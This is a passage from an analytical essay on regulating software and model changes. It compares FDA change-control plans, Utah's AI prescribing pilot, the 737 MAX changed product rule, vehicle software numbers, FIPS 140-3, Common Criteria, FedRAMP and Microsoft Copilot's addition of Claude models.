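The FDA's public database has a field that shows whether a device has an authorised plan, and Fibresolve's entry is marked "Yes". The clearance number stays the same when Imvaria updates the software under the plan, so a hospital cannot tell from the number which version it has.

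The FDA says that a new version of a device generally needs a new *unique device identifier*, a code on the label that hospitals can record. It also recommends that labels describe the changes made under a plan and the device's current performance, for instance in a version history. In Ristea and Mavroudis's terms, a claim tied to the device identifier is much more likely to stay bound than one tied to the name "Fibresolve".

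Plans are still uncommon. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* counted 168 such devices from 2024 and found that 28 (16.7%) had a plan. More than half of the 28 were in radiology, where a device often gives a narrow answer that its maker can check against a diagnosis. Only 77 of the 168 public summaries reported patients' sex, race or ethnicity. Without those details, clinicians cannot judge whether an update has been tested on the kinds of patients they treat.

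### Can a device drift under its plan?

*FDA-Regulated AI-Enabled Medical Devices With Pediatric Indications* raises the concern that an algorithm which keeps learning could diverge from the version the FDA reviewed. A plan lets a manufacturer release successive versions without further review, which might seem to make this worse. But the surgical white paper *Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation* argues that a plan sets the acceptance criteria beforehand, and that requiring a submission for each refinement would keep improvements from patients. *Predetermined Change Control Plans* adds that one-off validation is inadequate for software that is bound to change.

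Fibresolve's fixed limits allow much less drift than its ten-point margin would alone. If Imvaria compared each version only with the one before, several small losses within that margin could add up to a large one. But to show at the usual 5% significance level that sensitivity exceeds the fixed limit of 30%, a version must flag at least 33 of the 83 patients with IPF. Version 1 flagged 34, so on this test a later version could miss only one more patient than version 1 did and still pass.

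The reply is therefore convincing for anything the plan measures with a fixed limit, but weaker for small groups. About 86% of the test patients were white, which leaves roughly 43 others, and only some of those had IPF. Accuracy could fall considerably among them without causing the overall result to fail. A fixed limit also cannot protect a quality that nobody thought to measure.

American law also prevents a device that has slowly drifted for the worse from lowering the standard for later devices. A competitor that seeks clearance by comparing its device with one that has a plan must use the version the FDA cleared before any changes under the plan. If the original device's manufacturer later applies for a further change, however, the FDA does not intend to re-examine updates that followed the plan, so it relies on the original plan having been good enough.

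### Replacing a supplier's language model

Imvaria trains its own models, but many companies that want to build a medical device on a language model would have to rent the model. None of the six hypothetical devices in the 2024 guidance is built on a language model. The FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee discussed generative AI in medical devices in November 2024, and its use in mental health a year later.

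Fibresolve's plan allows a new architecture, so replacing a model is not in itself too large a change for a plan to cover. A plan for a rented language model would be most credible if the device had a narrow task. For example, a device might read referral letters and mark each one urgent or routine. Its maker could name the supplier, require a dated snapshot, and promise to test every replacement on 1,000 letters that doctors have already sorted. The maker could also limit how many urgent cases the software may miss and have staff check every letter it marks routine for the first month.

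Even this plan would be harder to write than Imvaria's. The FDA expects test data to be independent of training data, but a supplier may not disclose what its model was trained on. The letters would have to be private, since published cases might be in the training data. The maker would also have to explain how it controls retraining that another company carries out. A plan that listed "the supplier's next model" as the change would not specify what is being modified.

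Changes to a device that writes free-form advice to patients would be much harder to approve in advance. Fibresolve has two possible outputs, so a tester can count every error. A device that gives advice can invent a dose, miss a warning sign or reassure someone who needs an ambulance, and its next model may make mistakes that the last one never did. The maker could test for the errors it knows about, but the FDA would have to decide in advance that testing for those was enough.

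Then there is the supplier's timetable. Imvaria's 510(k) reached the FDA on 30 June 2025, and the clearance came on 7 November, 130 days later. Suppose a supplier gives 90 days' notice that it will retire a model, as OpenAI did when it removed o3 from ChatGPT. A device maker without a plan that applied on the first day, with all its tests already finished, would still have to wait

130 − 90 = 40 days

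after the old model disappeared, if the review took as long as Imvaria's. With a plan, it could use the 90 days to test the replacement and switch in time.

But if the replacement failed, the plan would forbid its use. The supplier would have withdrawn the old model, so the maker could be left with no version to run. Imvaria can fall back on version 1 because it controls the weights. Other makers could get similar protection by using a model with downloadable weights, or through a contract that keeps the old version available until a replacement passes. Hospitals have reason to ask about this when choosing a device, because its clearance is little help if the model is no longer available.

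A supplier could also change a model without announcing it. The FDA says manufacturers should know which versions of off-the-shelf software their devices contain, even if they did not have to list them in a 510(k). With an online model, they may not be able to find out, given how often the backend codes changed for OpenAI's dated snapshots. As with Ada, nightly tests would at least show the manufacturer when to stop the device.

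### The European list of significant changes

EU guidance known as MDCG 2020-3 instead sorts software changes largely by type. It applies to devices still sold under certificates that predate the current Medical Device Regulation, which they can keep for a transitional period unless their design or intended purpose changes significantly. The guidance generally treats a changed algorithm or a new diagnostic feature as significant, but not a bug fix or a security update.

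A list like this is quicker to apply than the FDA's questions about risk, and a company would find it hard to argue that a new model wasn't a changed algorithm. But a list also takes less account of evidence. Version 2 of Fibresolve would count as a changed algorithm however closely its answers matched the old ones.

An update to a device under the current regulation may also be a significant change that requires a new conformity assessment. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* reports that the cost and paperwork of reassessment often lead manufacturers to leave the model unchanged after release. That keeps the old evidence valid, but the model may become less accurate as patients and equipment change. The proposed reform would introduce change-control plans like the American ones. These would help only with changes that a manufacturer can foresee when it applies, and makers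 of novel AI devices often cannot foresee what they will need to change.

### Utah's prescribing pilot

Utah has tried to manage uncertainty differently, by having doctors check an AI system's early decisions and then check fewer as it builds up a record. In January 2026, the state began a pilot with Doctronic, a company whose AI renews prescriptions for chronic conditions such as diabetes and high blood pressure. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's (2026) agreement with the company lasts 12 months. According to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, a physician must review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug. After that, the AI can prescribe alone, and reviewers sample about 10% of its prescriptions.

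The Utah Department of Commerce stresses that such an agreement temporarily removes regulatory barriers and does not endorse or approve the technology. Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program* describes a letter of 20 April 2026 in which the state's Medical Licensing Board strongly recommended suspending the Doctronic pilot. Eleven of the board's 14 members signed the letter, and the department replied the next day in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026).

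The threshold counts renewals rather than model versions. It is unclear whether a new model would restart the count, but there is a good reason why it should. If physicians check 250 renewals and find no serious errors, they can be about 95% confident that the true rate of serious errors is below 1.2%, but only for the model that made those decisions. Doctronic's pilot already has a similar rule for drugs, under which a good record with one class does not exempt the AI from review in another.

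Suppose the company switched models after the 250th renewal, and the new one made a serious error in 1% of cases. If physicians reviewed every renewal, they would see an error after about 100 on average. With a 10% sample, it would take about

1 / (0.01 × 0.1) = 1,000 renewals

and by then around ten patients would have received a bad prescription.

Restarting the count after every minor update would be wasteful and might discourage a company from fixing faults. Before switching models, the company could first run all 250 reviewed cases through the new model and have a physician examine each case where its decision differed from the old model's. If there were few differences and none was dangerous, a shorter period of full review might be enough. Utah could write this rule into its agreements as a small change-control plan, with the number of permitted differences set in advance.

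## Aircraft and cars: type approval and changed software

Aviation regulators usually receive a finished design for a changed aircraft, rather than a change-control plan, and must decide how much of the old approval still applies. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves a design by issuing a type certificate. A manufacturer that alters the design usually applies for an amended certificate, which adds the new version to the existing type. The Boeing 737 MAX flew under an amendment to a certificate from 1967. Two of these aircraft crashed within five months of each other, killing all 346 people on board.

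### The changed product rule

Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 21.19 Changes requiring a new type certificate*, a manufacturer needs a new certificate if a change is so extensive that the FAA would have to investigate compliance almost from scratch. For lesser changes, the *changed product rule* determines which safety requirements apply. The choice matters because the FAA tightens its requirements over time, and a design from the 1960s may not meet the current ones.

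The rule is in the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 21.101 Designation of applicable regulations*. By default, the change and the areas it affects must meet the requirements in force when the manufacturer applies. The manufacturer can use older requirements, but generally none older than those in the existing certificate, if

- the FAA finds that the change is not significant;
- the change does not affect the part of the aircraft in question; or
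- meeting the newer requirement would add nothing material to safety, or would be impractical.

The FAA must consider each change together with all relevant earlier ones, so a manufacturer should not be able to split a large redesign into small steps. A change is automatically significant if the assumptions behind the original certification no longer hold.

Until 2012, the rule required the "changed product" to comply. The FAA's *Type Certification Procedures for Changed Products* (2013) explains that the agency replaced that phrase with "change and areas affected by the change" because it had never meant manufacturers to recertify the whole aircraft. This is reasonable, since fitting new seats should not require testing the wings again, but the result depends on correctly identifying everything that a change affects.

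### Why Boeing kept the 737

In December 2010 Airbus launched the A320neo, promising up to 15% better fuel efficiency from its engines. Boeing had been planning an entirely new aircraft, but in spring 2011 American Airlines, which had bought only from Boeing for over a decade, warned that it was about to order hundreds of Airbus jets. Boeing decided to put new engines on the 737 instead. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the committee's Democratic staff, cites an analyst's estimate that this would cost about $3 billion, compared with about $10 billion for a new aircraft.

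Keeping the type also helped to sell the MAX. Boeing wanted pilots of the previous 737 to be able to switch to it without simulator training, which would have taken time and cost airlines money.

The new engines were larger and sat higher and further forward, which made the nose more likely to pitch up in some conditions and risk a stall. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, a surface at the tail. The aircraft had two sensors measuring the angle between the wings and the oncoming air, but MCAS relied on only one at a time.

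In 2013 Boeing staff decided not to emphasise that MCAS was a new function, because they feared "a greater certification and training impact". A Boeing employee authorised to act on the FAA's behalf agreed, and the House committee found no evidence that this employee told the FAA about the decision.

### How the assessment fell behind the design

After the crashes, the FAA asked a team from its own staff, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities to examine how it had certified the flight controls. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) found that the assessment of MCAS had not kept up with changes to its design.

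Boeing first designed MCAS for certain high-speed turns. During flight testing, Boeing extended the software to low speeds but did not update the certification plans or a preliminary safety assessment to reflect this. Many of the documents were revisions of papers for the previous 737, so the description of MCAS was scattered among several documents. Some FAA staff knew that MCAS existed, but they would not have learned key details from the documents, such as its inputs and the limits of its authority.

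Boeing also assumed that a pilot would respond to a malfunction within four seconds, one to recognise it and three to react. MCAS moved the stabiliser by 0.27 degrees a second, so before the pilot responded it would move

0.27 × 4 ≈ 1.1 degrees

which Boeing thought a pilot could easily overcome. But the Joint Authorities Technical Review could find no studies to support the response times in the FAA's guidance. The House committee reports that in 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS in a simulator, and found the condition "catastrophic". In ten seconds, the stabiliser could move more than twice as far as in four.

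The sensors fell into a gap in the changed product rule itself. They were the same as on the previous 737 and unaffected by the changes, so they were not part of "the change and areas affected by the change". But MCAS depended on them, so a faulty reading could now move the stabiliser and push the nose down, which it could not have done in this way on the older aircraft. The Joint Authorities Technical Review recommended widening the rule to include "areas affecting a change".

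The FAA had also left much of the work to Boeing. It initially let Boeing's certification unit accept about 40% of the plans, and later handed over more, including safety documents on MCAS. Boeing's unit had about 1,500 people, while the FAA office overseeing it had 45, including 24 engineers. The reviewers objected that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to judge independently whether Boeing's work was adequate. They did not object to delegation itself, which is common around the world.

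The published certification data named the right aircraft but described the assessment's scope inaccurately, which could have misled even a careful reader. The data implied that a requirement on equipment used by pilots applied to the whole aircraft, although Boeing had applied it only in part and had never assessed MCAS against it.

### The crashes and the findings

On 28 October 2018, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight to Jakarta. An off-duty pilot in the cockpit recognised what was happening and told the crew to cut power to the stabiliser, and they landed safely. The captain's maintenance entry did not mention this remedy. A different crew flew the same aircraft the next day, and MCAS pushed its nose down more than 20 times before it crashed into the sea, killing 189 people. On 10 March 2019, another faulty reading triggered MCAS on an Ethiopian Airlines flight, which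 crashed six minutes after take-off, killing 157 people.

Boeing had removed information on MCAS from the draft pilot manual. An alert that should have warned crews when the two sensors disagreed did not work on most of the aircraft, and Boeing kept delivering them after it learned of the fault. The FAA grounded the MAX three days after the second crash, by which time several other countries had already done so. In its account of the repairs, the FAA (2021) listed MCAS's reliance on a single sensor as the first safety issue and its repeated commands as the second.

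The Joint Authorities Technical Review concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed the changed product rule, but that the rule, while adequate for separate changes, dealt poorly with cumulative effects and with how systems and people interact. The House committee put more weight on Boeing's concealment and the FAA's weak oversight. It also argued that if a compliant aircraft type could crash twice in five months, the regulatory system was flawed. The MAX may not have complied in every respect, since the Technical Review asked the FAA to recheck three requirements, including one on stalls.

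### What the 2020 law changed

The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which Congress passed in December 2020, requires manufacturers to give the FAA safety-critical information, including details of systems that move the flight controls without a pilot's command. The Act limits how far the FAA can delegate work on critical design features before the agency has examined the manufacturer's assumptions about pilots. It also gives the agency more control over which company employees can act on the FAA's behalf.

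The Act kept amended certificates. It required the FAA to work with foreign regulators on re-evaluating them, but in August 2026 the rule still contained the phrase "the change and areas affected by the change". The only amendment to the rule since the crashes, made in 2024, added fuel-efficiency standards.

Congress also set a deadline of December 2022 for certifying large airliners without a modern system of crew alerts. As the deadline approached, two more versions of the MAX were still awaiting approval, and Congress exempted them in return for other safety improvements. One argument for the exemption was that pilots would be safer if all versions of the MAX had similar cockpits. That may be true, but it also shows how an old design can be kept because earlier versions already use it.

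### How far the comparison with an AI product goes

The MAX and an AI product such as the tutor Ada can both benefit from an earlier version's reputation. Ada could also have a problem like the one with the MAX's sensor. Suppose a new feature lets Ada alert an adult when a pupil seems at risk, using the school's old contact list. The list is unchanged, and its mistakes did little harm when the school used it only for newsletters. Now an outdated entry could send a child's account of abuse to the wrong person. A test of only the new feature, with a correct address, would miss this.

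In other ways, the MAX was better controlled than most AI products. Boeing gave the FAA a list of 201 significant changes from the previous model, although MCAS appeared in it only briefly. Airlines, unlike Ada's pupils, knew they were getting a new version. Each aircraft also had to match the approved design.

Much of the evidence on the older 737 was still relevant to the MAX, whereas much less of the evidence on Ada still applies after a model swap. Under a test like the FAA's for a new certificate, the January version of Ada would be closer to a new type than to a derivative. Investigators could also trace the MAX's dives from a sensor through MCAS to the stabiliser, but nobody can yet explain a language model's bad answer so completely. On the other hand, an AI company that has kept the old version can often restore it within a day, while the MAX was out of service in the United States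 for 20 months.

### Cars: a number linked to the approval

Carmakers send new software to vehicles that customers already own. UN Regulation No. 156, in force since 2021, sets out how they must manage this. The EU has applied it to new types of vehicle since July 2022 and to all new vehicles since July 2024. In the United States, carmakers certify their own vehicles instead of using this system.

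Under the regulation, an authority first assesses the maker's process for handling updates and issues a certificate for it, valid for up to three years. Approval of a vehicle type is a separate step. The regulation also provides for an *RX software identification number*, or RXSWIN, where X is the number of the UN regulation concerned. Steering comes under Regulation No. 79, so steering software has the number R79SWIN.

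Suppose a maker wants its lane-keeping software to steer more firmly in bends. It would proceed roughly as follows.

1. The maker records the old and new versions, with data for checking that nobody has altered the files, and identifies which cars can take the update.
2. It looks for other systems that depend on the same software, such as a lane-departure warning.
3. It assesses whether the update affects an approved function, adds a function, or alters a setting that the law defines. Firmer steering affects an approved function.
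4. It takes the change to the approval authority, which may require new tests before it extends the approval or issues a new one. The maker then changes the R79SWIN.
5. It tells owners about the update and installs it only when this is safe. If a wireless installation fails, the car must return to the previous version or enter a safe state.

If the update only corrected a spelling mistake on the dashboard, the maker would record why it did not affect the approval and leave the number unchanged. An inspector can read the number through the car's standard diagnostic port and look up the approval. If a maker does not store the number in the car, it must declare the software versions to the authority.

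The R79SWIN identifies the exact software less precisely than a hash, because the carmaker can fix a minor fault without changing the number. But the carmaker must keep a record of which software versions belong to each number, so a regulator can trace the number to a configuration. The weakness is that the carmaker is the first to judge which changes matter. If it wrongly decides at step 3 that an update is harmless, the number will stay the same and the inspector will see nothing unusual.

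The number also covers only what the UN regulations cover. A maker that replaced the language model in a car's voice assistant would still have to check whether the change affected safety systems. But if the assistant could only hold conversations, the change would probably leave every number the same, because these regulations, like the American toy standard, set no limits on conversation.

For automated driving, the approval covers the software itself. UN Regulation No. 157, which covers systems that take over driving in certain motorway conditions, has its own software identification number, R157SWIN, and requires the maker to follow the rules on managing updates. A change to the approved driving function therefore goes back to the authority, just as the change to firmer steering does.

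The UN's newer rules for automated driving rely more on a safety case, an audit of the company's safety management, and monitoring of vehicles on the road. Under this approach, a maker that replaces the driving model has to show that the safety case still holds, and passing the old track tests would be only part of that.

### Can engineers assess a local change locally?

The changed product rule and Regulation No. 156 both let a manufacturer keep evidence about parts that a change does not affect. Cassano, Grigorova and colleagues argue in *Is Current Incremental Safety Assurance Sound?* (2015) that this practice can fail even when every old test result remains true.

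Safety arguments are *defeasible*, meaning that new information can overturn a conclusion without showing that the earlier evidence was false. They therefore cannot simply be added together like valid arguments in ordinary logic, where if premises A establish *p* and premises B establish *q*, then A and B together establish both.

For example, the firm has found in tests that Ada's phone number filter blocks every number written in digits, and staff have found that the old model always writes numbers in digits. Together these findings support the claim that no pupil will receive a phone number from Ada. The new model sometimes spells numbers out in words. The claim is now false, even though the filter's test results are still accurate and the new model may have passed all its own tests.

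Cassano and colleagues give a similar case from General Motors, which recalled 2.6 million cars because a small part held the ignition key too loosely, and the switch could slip out of the "run" position while the car was moving. This cut the engine and could disable the power steering and the airbags. The researchers think the airbag software probably assumed that a car with its key in the "accessory" position was parked, which was reasonable until the switch became loose. Engineers who checked only whether the part worked as a switch would not have thought of the airbags.

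Their other example is an all-metal hip implant that Johnson & Johnson introduced in 2005. The FDA cleared it without clinical trials, as substantially equivalent to an earlier implant of metal and plastic. The metal wore away and released particles into patients' blood and tissue. The implant's line of predecessors included 95 devices over more than five decades. Many small differences could therefore have accumulated since anyone last examined a design thoroughly.

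Two well-chosen failures cannot show how often the practice goes wrong. Cassano and colleagues accept that it seems to work well when experienced engineers pay close attention to the effects of each change, though outsiders struggle to check whether they did. They propose that companies keep an explicit safety case recording what each piece of evidence relies on, rather than start again after every change, which would be unaffordable for products that change often. For the filter, the company would record that it blocks phone numbers *provided that* the model writes them in digits, so anyone replacing the model would know to check this.

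### Safety cases assembled from parts

In *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment* (2026), Zhao proposes automating much of this work because developers who release new models weekly cannot wait for someone to rewrite a long document by hand. Zhao breaks the safety case into small machine-readable records. Each record contains a property, how it was measured, the result, the test conditions, the location of the evidence and a hash of the component. In Ristea and Mavroudis's terms, the hash binds the claim to that component.

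Rules then determine what happens to these records when developers change or combine components. For example, a dataset may have a record stating that it contains no personal information. Once a model has trained on the data, a yes-or-no answer is no longer enough, because the model might have memorised parts of it. The rules then replace the record with one for resistance to memorisation, which somebody must measure. Other rules make one claim depend on several others. An assistant that answers from stored documents might count as truthful only if the documents are accurate and its search tool finds the right ones often enough. The software blocks the release if a required record is missing or a score is too low.

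The weakness is in the rules for combining results. Zhao considers two models that vote on an answer, one with a robustness score of 0.8 against attacks and the other with 0.6, and suggests that a cautious rule might give the pair the lower score. But suppose the pair succeeds only if both models answer correctly, and attacks fool them on different questions. The first fails on 20% of questions and the second on another 40%, so the score for the pair is

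1 − 0.2 − 0.4 = 0.4

which is worse than either model alone. The supposedly cautious rule is therefore safe only under assumptions about how the models fail, and these need testing on the combined system. This is the objection that Cassano and colleagues had made to adding safety arguments together.

A record of dependencies would still have helped in some of these cases. Boeing's engineers knew that MCAS took its reading from one sensor, and somebody at General Motors presumably knew when the airbags switched off. If they had recorded these facts as conditions of the safety claims, a reviewer would have had a clear reason to re-examine the old evidence. Such a record would have helped less with the hip implant, where the problem was how a new combination of materials behaved in the body. Only a test of the implant itself, or close monitoring of patients, was likely to reveal that.

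Language models have both kinds of problem. Ada's maker can write down that its filter expects digits, but it cannot list every tendency of the old model that Ada's good behaviour happened to depend on. After changing models, the firm could use its list to decide which claims to recheck first, but it would still need to test whole conversations with the finished tutor.

The firm cannot leave the list to the model's developer either. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) describe in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* how hard it is to assess an electric motor for cars without knowing its use. A car might have one motor on the rear axle, one for each rear wheel or one for every wheel, and analysing all the possibilities is harder than analysing one real design. A language model has far more possible uses than a motor, so its developer is unlikely to foresee what a tutor for twelve-year-olds will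 rely on.

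## Security certificates: one version at a time

A carmaker can fix a minor fault without changing the software number linked to its approval. FIPS 140-3 and Common Criteria, two certification schemes for security products, are stricter. Both certify one exact version, so a vendor that changes its code has an uncertified product until somebody has assessed the change.

### What a FIPS 140-3 certificate covers

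A *cryptographic module* is the part of a product that encrypts data and manages keys. It may be a chip, a program or both. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security jointly validate these modules, currently against the FIPS 140-3 standard. Accredited laboratories test the modules, and the two agencies review the reports and issue certificates. US federal agencies that need encryption must use validated modules. NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Cryptographic Module Validation Program Management Manual* (2025) treats data encrypted by any other module as "unprotected plaintext".

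The certificate lists the module's version, its vendor, and the environment in which the laboratory tested it, such as the operating system and processor. If the vendor patches the module, the patched version is not validated, though the old one still is. NIST's *FIPS Validation and Updates, Patches, and CVEs* (2016) explains that this is because the programme can give assurance only for the configuration a laboratory tested. In Ristea and Mavroudis's terms, the certificate is a bound claim, and a buyer can check it by comparing version numbers.

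A vendor can usually get a changed module validated without starting again. NIST's manual sets out twelve kinds of submission, all of which go through a laboratory. The table shows seven of them, with NIST's 2026 fees. *Regression tests* repeat earlier tests to check that a change has not broken something else.

| Change | Laboratory's work | Certificate number | NIST fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contact details or grammar in the documents | No tests | Same | None |
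| Code that does not affect security | Confirms this and tests the requirements concerned | Same | $2,500 |
| A new operating system or processor | All regression tests | Same | $2,500 |
| A new brand on an identical module | Confirms that the module is identical | New | $2,500 |
| Repair of a published vulnerability | Tests the requirements concerned and runs some regression tests | Same | $2,500 |
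| Under 30% of security features | Tests the requirements concerned and runs all regression tests | New | $5,500 |
| Anything larger, or a new module | Full testing | New | $16,000–19,000 |

NIST's 30% limit applies separately to five groups of features, including algorithms, services and self-tests. Changing two of ten security services, for example, counts as 20%. A vendor could therefore change a quarter of every group and stay within the limit, though a laboratory would still repeat the tests and the module would have to meet all the latest guidance. Under the EU's one-third rule for modified AI models, a company below the threshold has no duty under the same rules to test anything.

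The rule on brands covers the reverse of Ada's situation, in which a company sells another firm's validated module under its own name with the original maker's agreement. The laboratory confirms that the module is identical, and NIST issues a new certificate that expires on the same date as the original. All the old evidence carries over because only the name has changed.

### The wait for a repaired version

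NIST's fee is a small part of the total cost. ABI Research's *The State of PQC Support from HSM OEMs* estimates that certification can easily cost more than $200,000, including laboratories and consultants, and take 18 to 30 months. It also describes a wait of nearly two years before NIST's review can begin, but that seems out of date. On 30 November 2026, only 13 of the 181 modules on NIST's *Modules In Process List* were shown as waiting for a review to start. Nine had entered that stage since late October. The other four, all SK hynix storage drives, had been waiting 11 to almost 16 months.

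The review still takes time once it starts. SafeLogic, which sells cryptographic software, submitted a module on 19 May 2026 (Archer, 2026, *CryptoComply 140-3 FIPS Provider with PQC Submitted to CMVP*). Six months later, NIST's list showed that the two sides were still resolving comments. The *FIPS 140 MIP entry* on sec-certs, a site that tracks certifications, records at least 341 days on the list for an Intel module that reached the final stage in May 2026. Sec-certs also found that a module from Amazon Web Services took at least 377 days.

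Software can change a lot in that time. The programming language Go has its own cryptographic module, and Geomys' *Go and FIPS 140 February update* (2026) reports that version 1.0.0 was still under review when work on validating version 1.26.0 was well advanced. In *Automation of the NIST Cryptographic Module Validation Program*, Celi, Calis and colleagues, a group of NIST staff and collaborators, acknowledge that reviews have "struggled to keep pace" with faster software releases. They are trying out standard digital formats for test evidence, which should reduce faulty submissions and speed up reviews.

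The delay can leave buyers using a version with a known flaw. Suppose researchers publish a flaw in version 3.1 of a module, and the vendor fixes it within a week in version 3.2. An agency that installs 3.2 is safer, but its data officially count as unprotected. Staying on 3.1 complies with the rules but leaves the agency exposed to attackers who can study the published flaw. *Automation of the NIST Cryptographic Module Validation Program (CMVP)*, from NIST's cybersecurity centre (NCCoE), calls this a dilemma for federal users.

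NIST strongly recommends installing the patch and then getting the new version validated quickly, though it leaves the decision to each agency. It has an expedited process for fixes for published vulnerabilities, so the delay for a patch is probably shorter than the waits of about a year. The flawed version may be the only one with a certificate until NIST validates the repaired one. NIST then normally revokes the flawed version's certificate.

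Certificates also expire even when the module has not changed. A full FIPS 140-3 validation lasts five years. *FIPS 140-2 Expiration* explains that the remaining certificates under the previous standard were due to move to a historical list on 22 September 2026, although agencies could keep using those modules in existing systems. An expiry date makes sense for AI assurances too, because new methods of attack can weaken old evidence about an unchanged model.

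### Common Criteria: minor and major changes

Common Criteria is an international standard for evaluating the security of products such as smart cards and firewalls. Its certificates also cover a specific version, which evaluators call the *target of evaluation*. Common Criteria's *Assurance Continuity* (2021) sets out how a changed version can benefit from the earlier evaluation, so that buyers get assured products in a "timely and efficient manner". The process has four main steps.

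1. The developer lists every change to the certified product and to the environment in which it develops the product.
2. It writes an *impact analysis report*, which works out how each change affects the evidence behind the certificate.
3. It classifies the overall effect on security as minor or major.
4. If the certification body agrees that the effect is minor, it adds the new version through *maintenance*, usually without a fresh evaluation. A major change goes to *re-evaluation*, in which evaluators examine the new version but can reuse earlier results that still apply.

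The Indian Common Criteria Certification Scheme's *Assurance Continuity Guidance* (2024) presents maintenance as a way to avoid "detailed and costly re-evaluation". Maintenance saves the most when engineers can trace exactly what a change affects. The Joint Interpretation Library's *Assurance Continuity* (2017), which applies the process to smart cards, also notes that a new version number does not mean repeating all the earlier work.

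According to Japan's certification body, IPA (2023), fixing a bug or supporting another operating environment can be a minor change if the security functions stay the same and the developer can demonstrate that no harm results. A change to how a security function works is likely to be major, and so is a change to the warnings or instructions for users. The instructions matter because a product can be secure only if people use it as the evaluators assumed. If Ada had such a certificate, dropping the advice that teachers should check its algebra would probably be a major change.

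After repeated maintenance, IPA asks the developer to check both the latest change and the total change since the original certification. IPA's *Impact Analysis Report Preparation Guidance* adds that maintenance does not extend the certificate's validity.

Maintenance also does not cover vulnerabilities or attack methods discovered after certification. It establishes that the developer's own change did no harm, but not that the product can resist the latest attacks. This would be a serious gap for a chatbot, because users keep finding new jailbreaks.

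By these criteria, replacing Ada's model would almost certainly be a major change, and the firm would have to test the new model before it could write the impact analysis.

### FedRAMP: notice of a change

Cloud services change too often for a certificate that covers one version. FedRAMP, which certifies cloud services for US federal agencies, instead requires providers to classify significant changes and give notice of some of them. Its current rules, *Significant Change Notification* (2026), date from 24 June. Providers can already adopt them, and they become compulsory for existing certifications from January 2027, with some extra time to adjust.

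| Class of change | Examples | Notice to agencies |
|---|---|---|
| Routine recurring | Ordinary patches; more server capacity | None |
| Adaptive | A difficult operating system update; a new model in an approved AI service, if federal data reach no new service | Within 10 business days after the change |
| Transformative | A large data centre migration; a new AI capability that brings in another company's service or trains on federal data | At least 30 and again 10 business days before; within 5 after the change, and within 5 after the checks |
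| Certification class change | Moving the whole service to another class | A new assessment comes first |

The provider decides which class applies and must keep records of its reasoning for FedRAMP. In an emergency, it can make even a transformative change immediately and complete the notices and assessment later. Significant changes mostly need no advance approval from the government. An earlier version of the rules, FedRAMP's *Significant Change Notifications*, states that agencies are expected to account for the resulting risk when they authorise a service.

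For AI, the classification of a change depends on where the data go. Suppose a benefits office uses an approved chat assistant, and the provider adds a new model that runs inside the same service. This is an adaptive change, so the office might not know for up to two weeks that a different model is answering claimants. If the provider instead sent the questions to another company's model, the office would get six weeks' warning, even if that model gave almost identical answers.

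This makes sense for a programme concerned with data security, but it provides little protection against a change in behaviour. After an adaptive change, the provider should verify that existing functions and the secure configuration still work, but it could do that without testing whether the new model gives claimants worse advice. A supplier's regular update to a model that keeps its name is harder to classify. A provider might treat it as a normal improvement in a regular development cycle, which counts as routine and needs no notice.

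The notices still give agencies more information than Ada's pupils get. Each one must include the reason for the change, its effect on customers, a security or business impact analysis, and the name of the person who approved it. The provider must keep the notices available for 12 months. An agency investigating a bad answer could find out when the model changed, if the provider classified the change correctly. Unlike attestation of a hosted model, the notice depends on the provider's word.

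### Anthropic's models in Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant in Word, Excel and other office software. It ran on OpenAI's models until September 2025, when Microsoft began to offer Anthropic's Claude models as well. McCann (2025) reports in *Microsoft 365 Copilot to Enable Anthropic Models by Default* that customers at first had to opt in and accept Anthropic's separate commercial terms.

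On 7 January 2026 Microsoft made Anthropic a *subprocessor*, a supplier that handles customers' data under Microsoft's contract and oversight. It also turned the Claude models on by default for most commercial customers outside Europe. Administrators had 30 days to decide after a new switch appeared in their settings on 8 December.

Microsoft told customers that several existing commitments would cover the new models, including its Product Terms, Data Protection Addendum and Enterprise Data Protection. Its Customer Copyright Commitment also applied in products that already had it.

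Other commitments did not cover Claude. The main one was the EU Data Boundary, Microsoft's promise to keep European customers' data within the region. Promises to process data in a particular country did not apply either. Microsoft therefore left the models off by default in the EU, the UK and European Free Trade Association countries such as Norway. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft to Enable Anthropic Models by Default* (2025) suggests the likely reason is that Anthropic processes the data in the United States. European customers who had opted in under Anthropic's terms had to opt in again, because their consent did not carry over to the new arrangement.

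US government customers could not use the Claude models in Copilot. Microsoft said in early 2026 that its government clouds did not offer them because they did not yet have FedRAMP certification. The certification for the rest of Copilot did not cover a new supplier's models, even though the product name was the same.

The European default soon changed for Word, Excel and PowerPoint. itelio's *Anthropic Models for Copilot in Word, Excel, and PowerPoint on by Default* reproduces a notice that Claude would be on by default from 4 May 2026, with data leaving the EU Data Boundary. The setting is on for European organisations that became customers after 25 March 2026, while Microsoft tells older customers to check their own default. A European firm that signed up in April could therefore have sent documents outside the boundary without anyone at the firm choosing to.

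Only an organisation's administrators can switch Claude off, and doing so may remove some features. In January the switch applied to the whole organisation. From late April, Microsoft planned to let administrators give particular users or groups access to outside models, including those of Elon Musk's xAI in the United States. Employees can choose Claude in some tools, such as Copilot's research assistant, and Copilot shows when Claude is in use.

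Microsoft's customers therefore had far better information than Kumma's owners, but the commitments Microsoft extended covered data, contracts and copyright. A law firm that used Copilot to summarise contracts would have learned from the notice that it needed to test again, but not whether Claude overlooked different clauses.

Microsoft's addition of Anthropic as a new outside supplier would probably have counted as a transformative change if the service had been under FedRAMP's current rules. Replacing one OpenAI model with another inside the approved service would more likely have counted as adaptive, even if it changed Copilot's answers more.

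### ISO/IEC 42001: certifying the organisation

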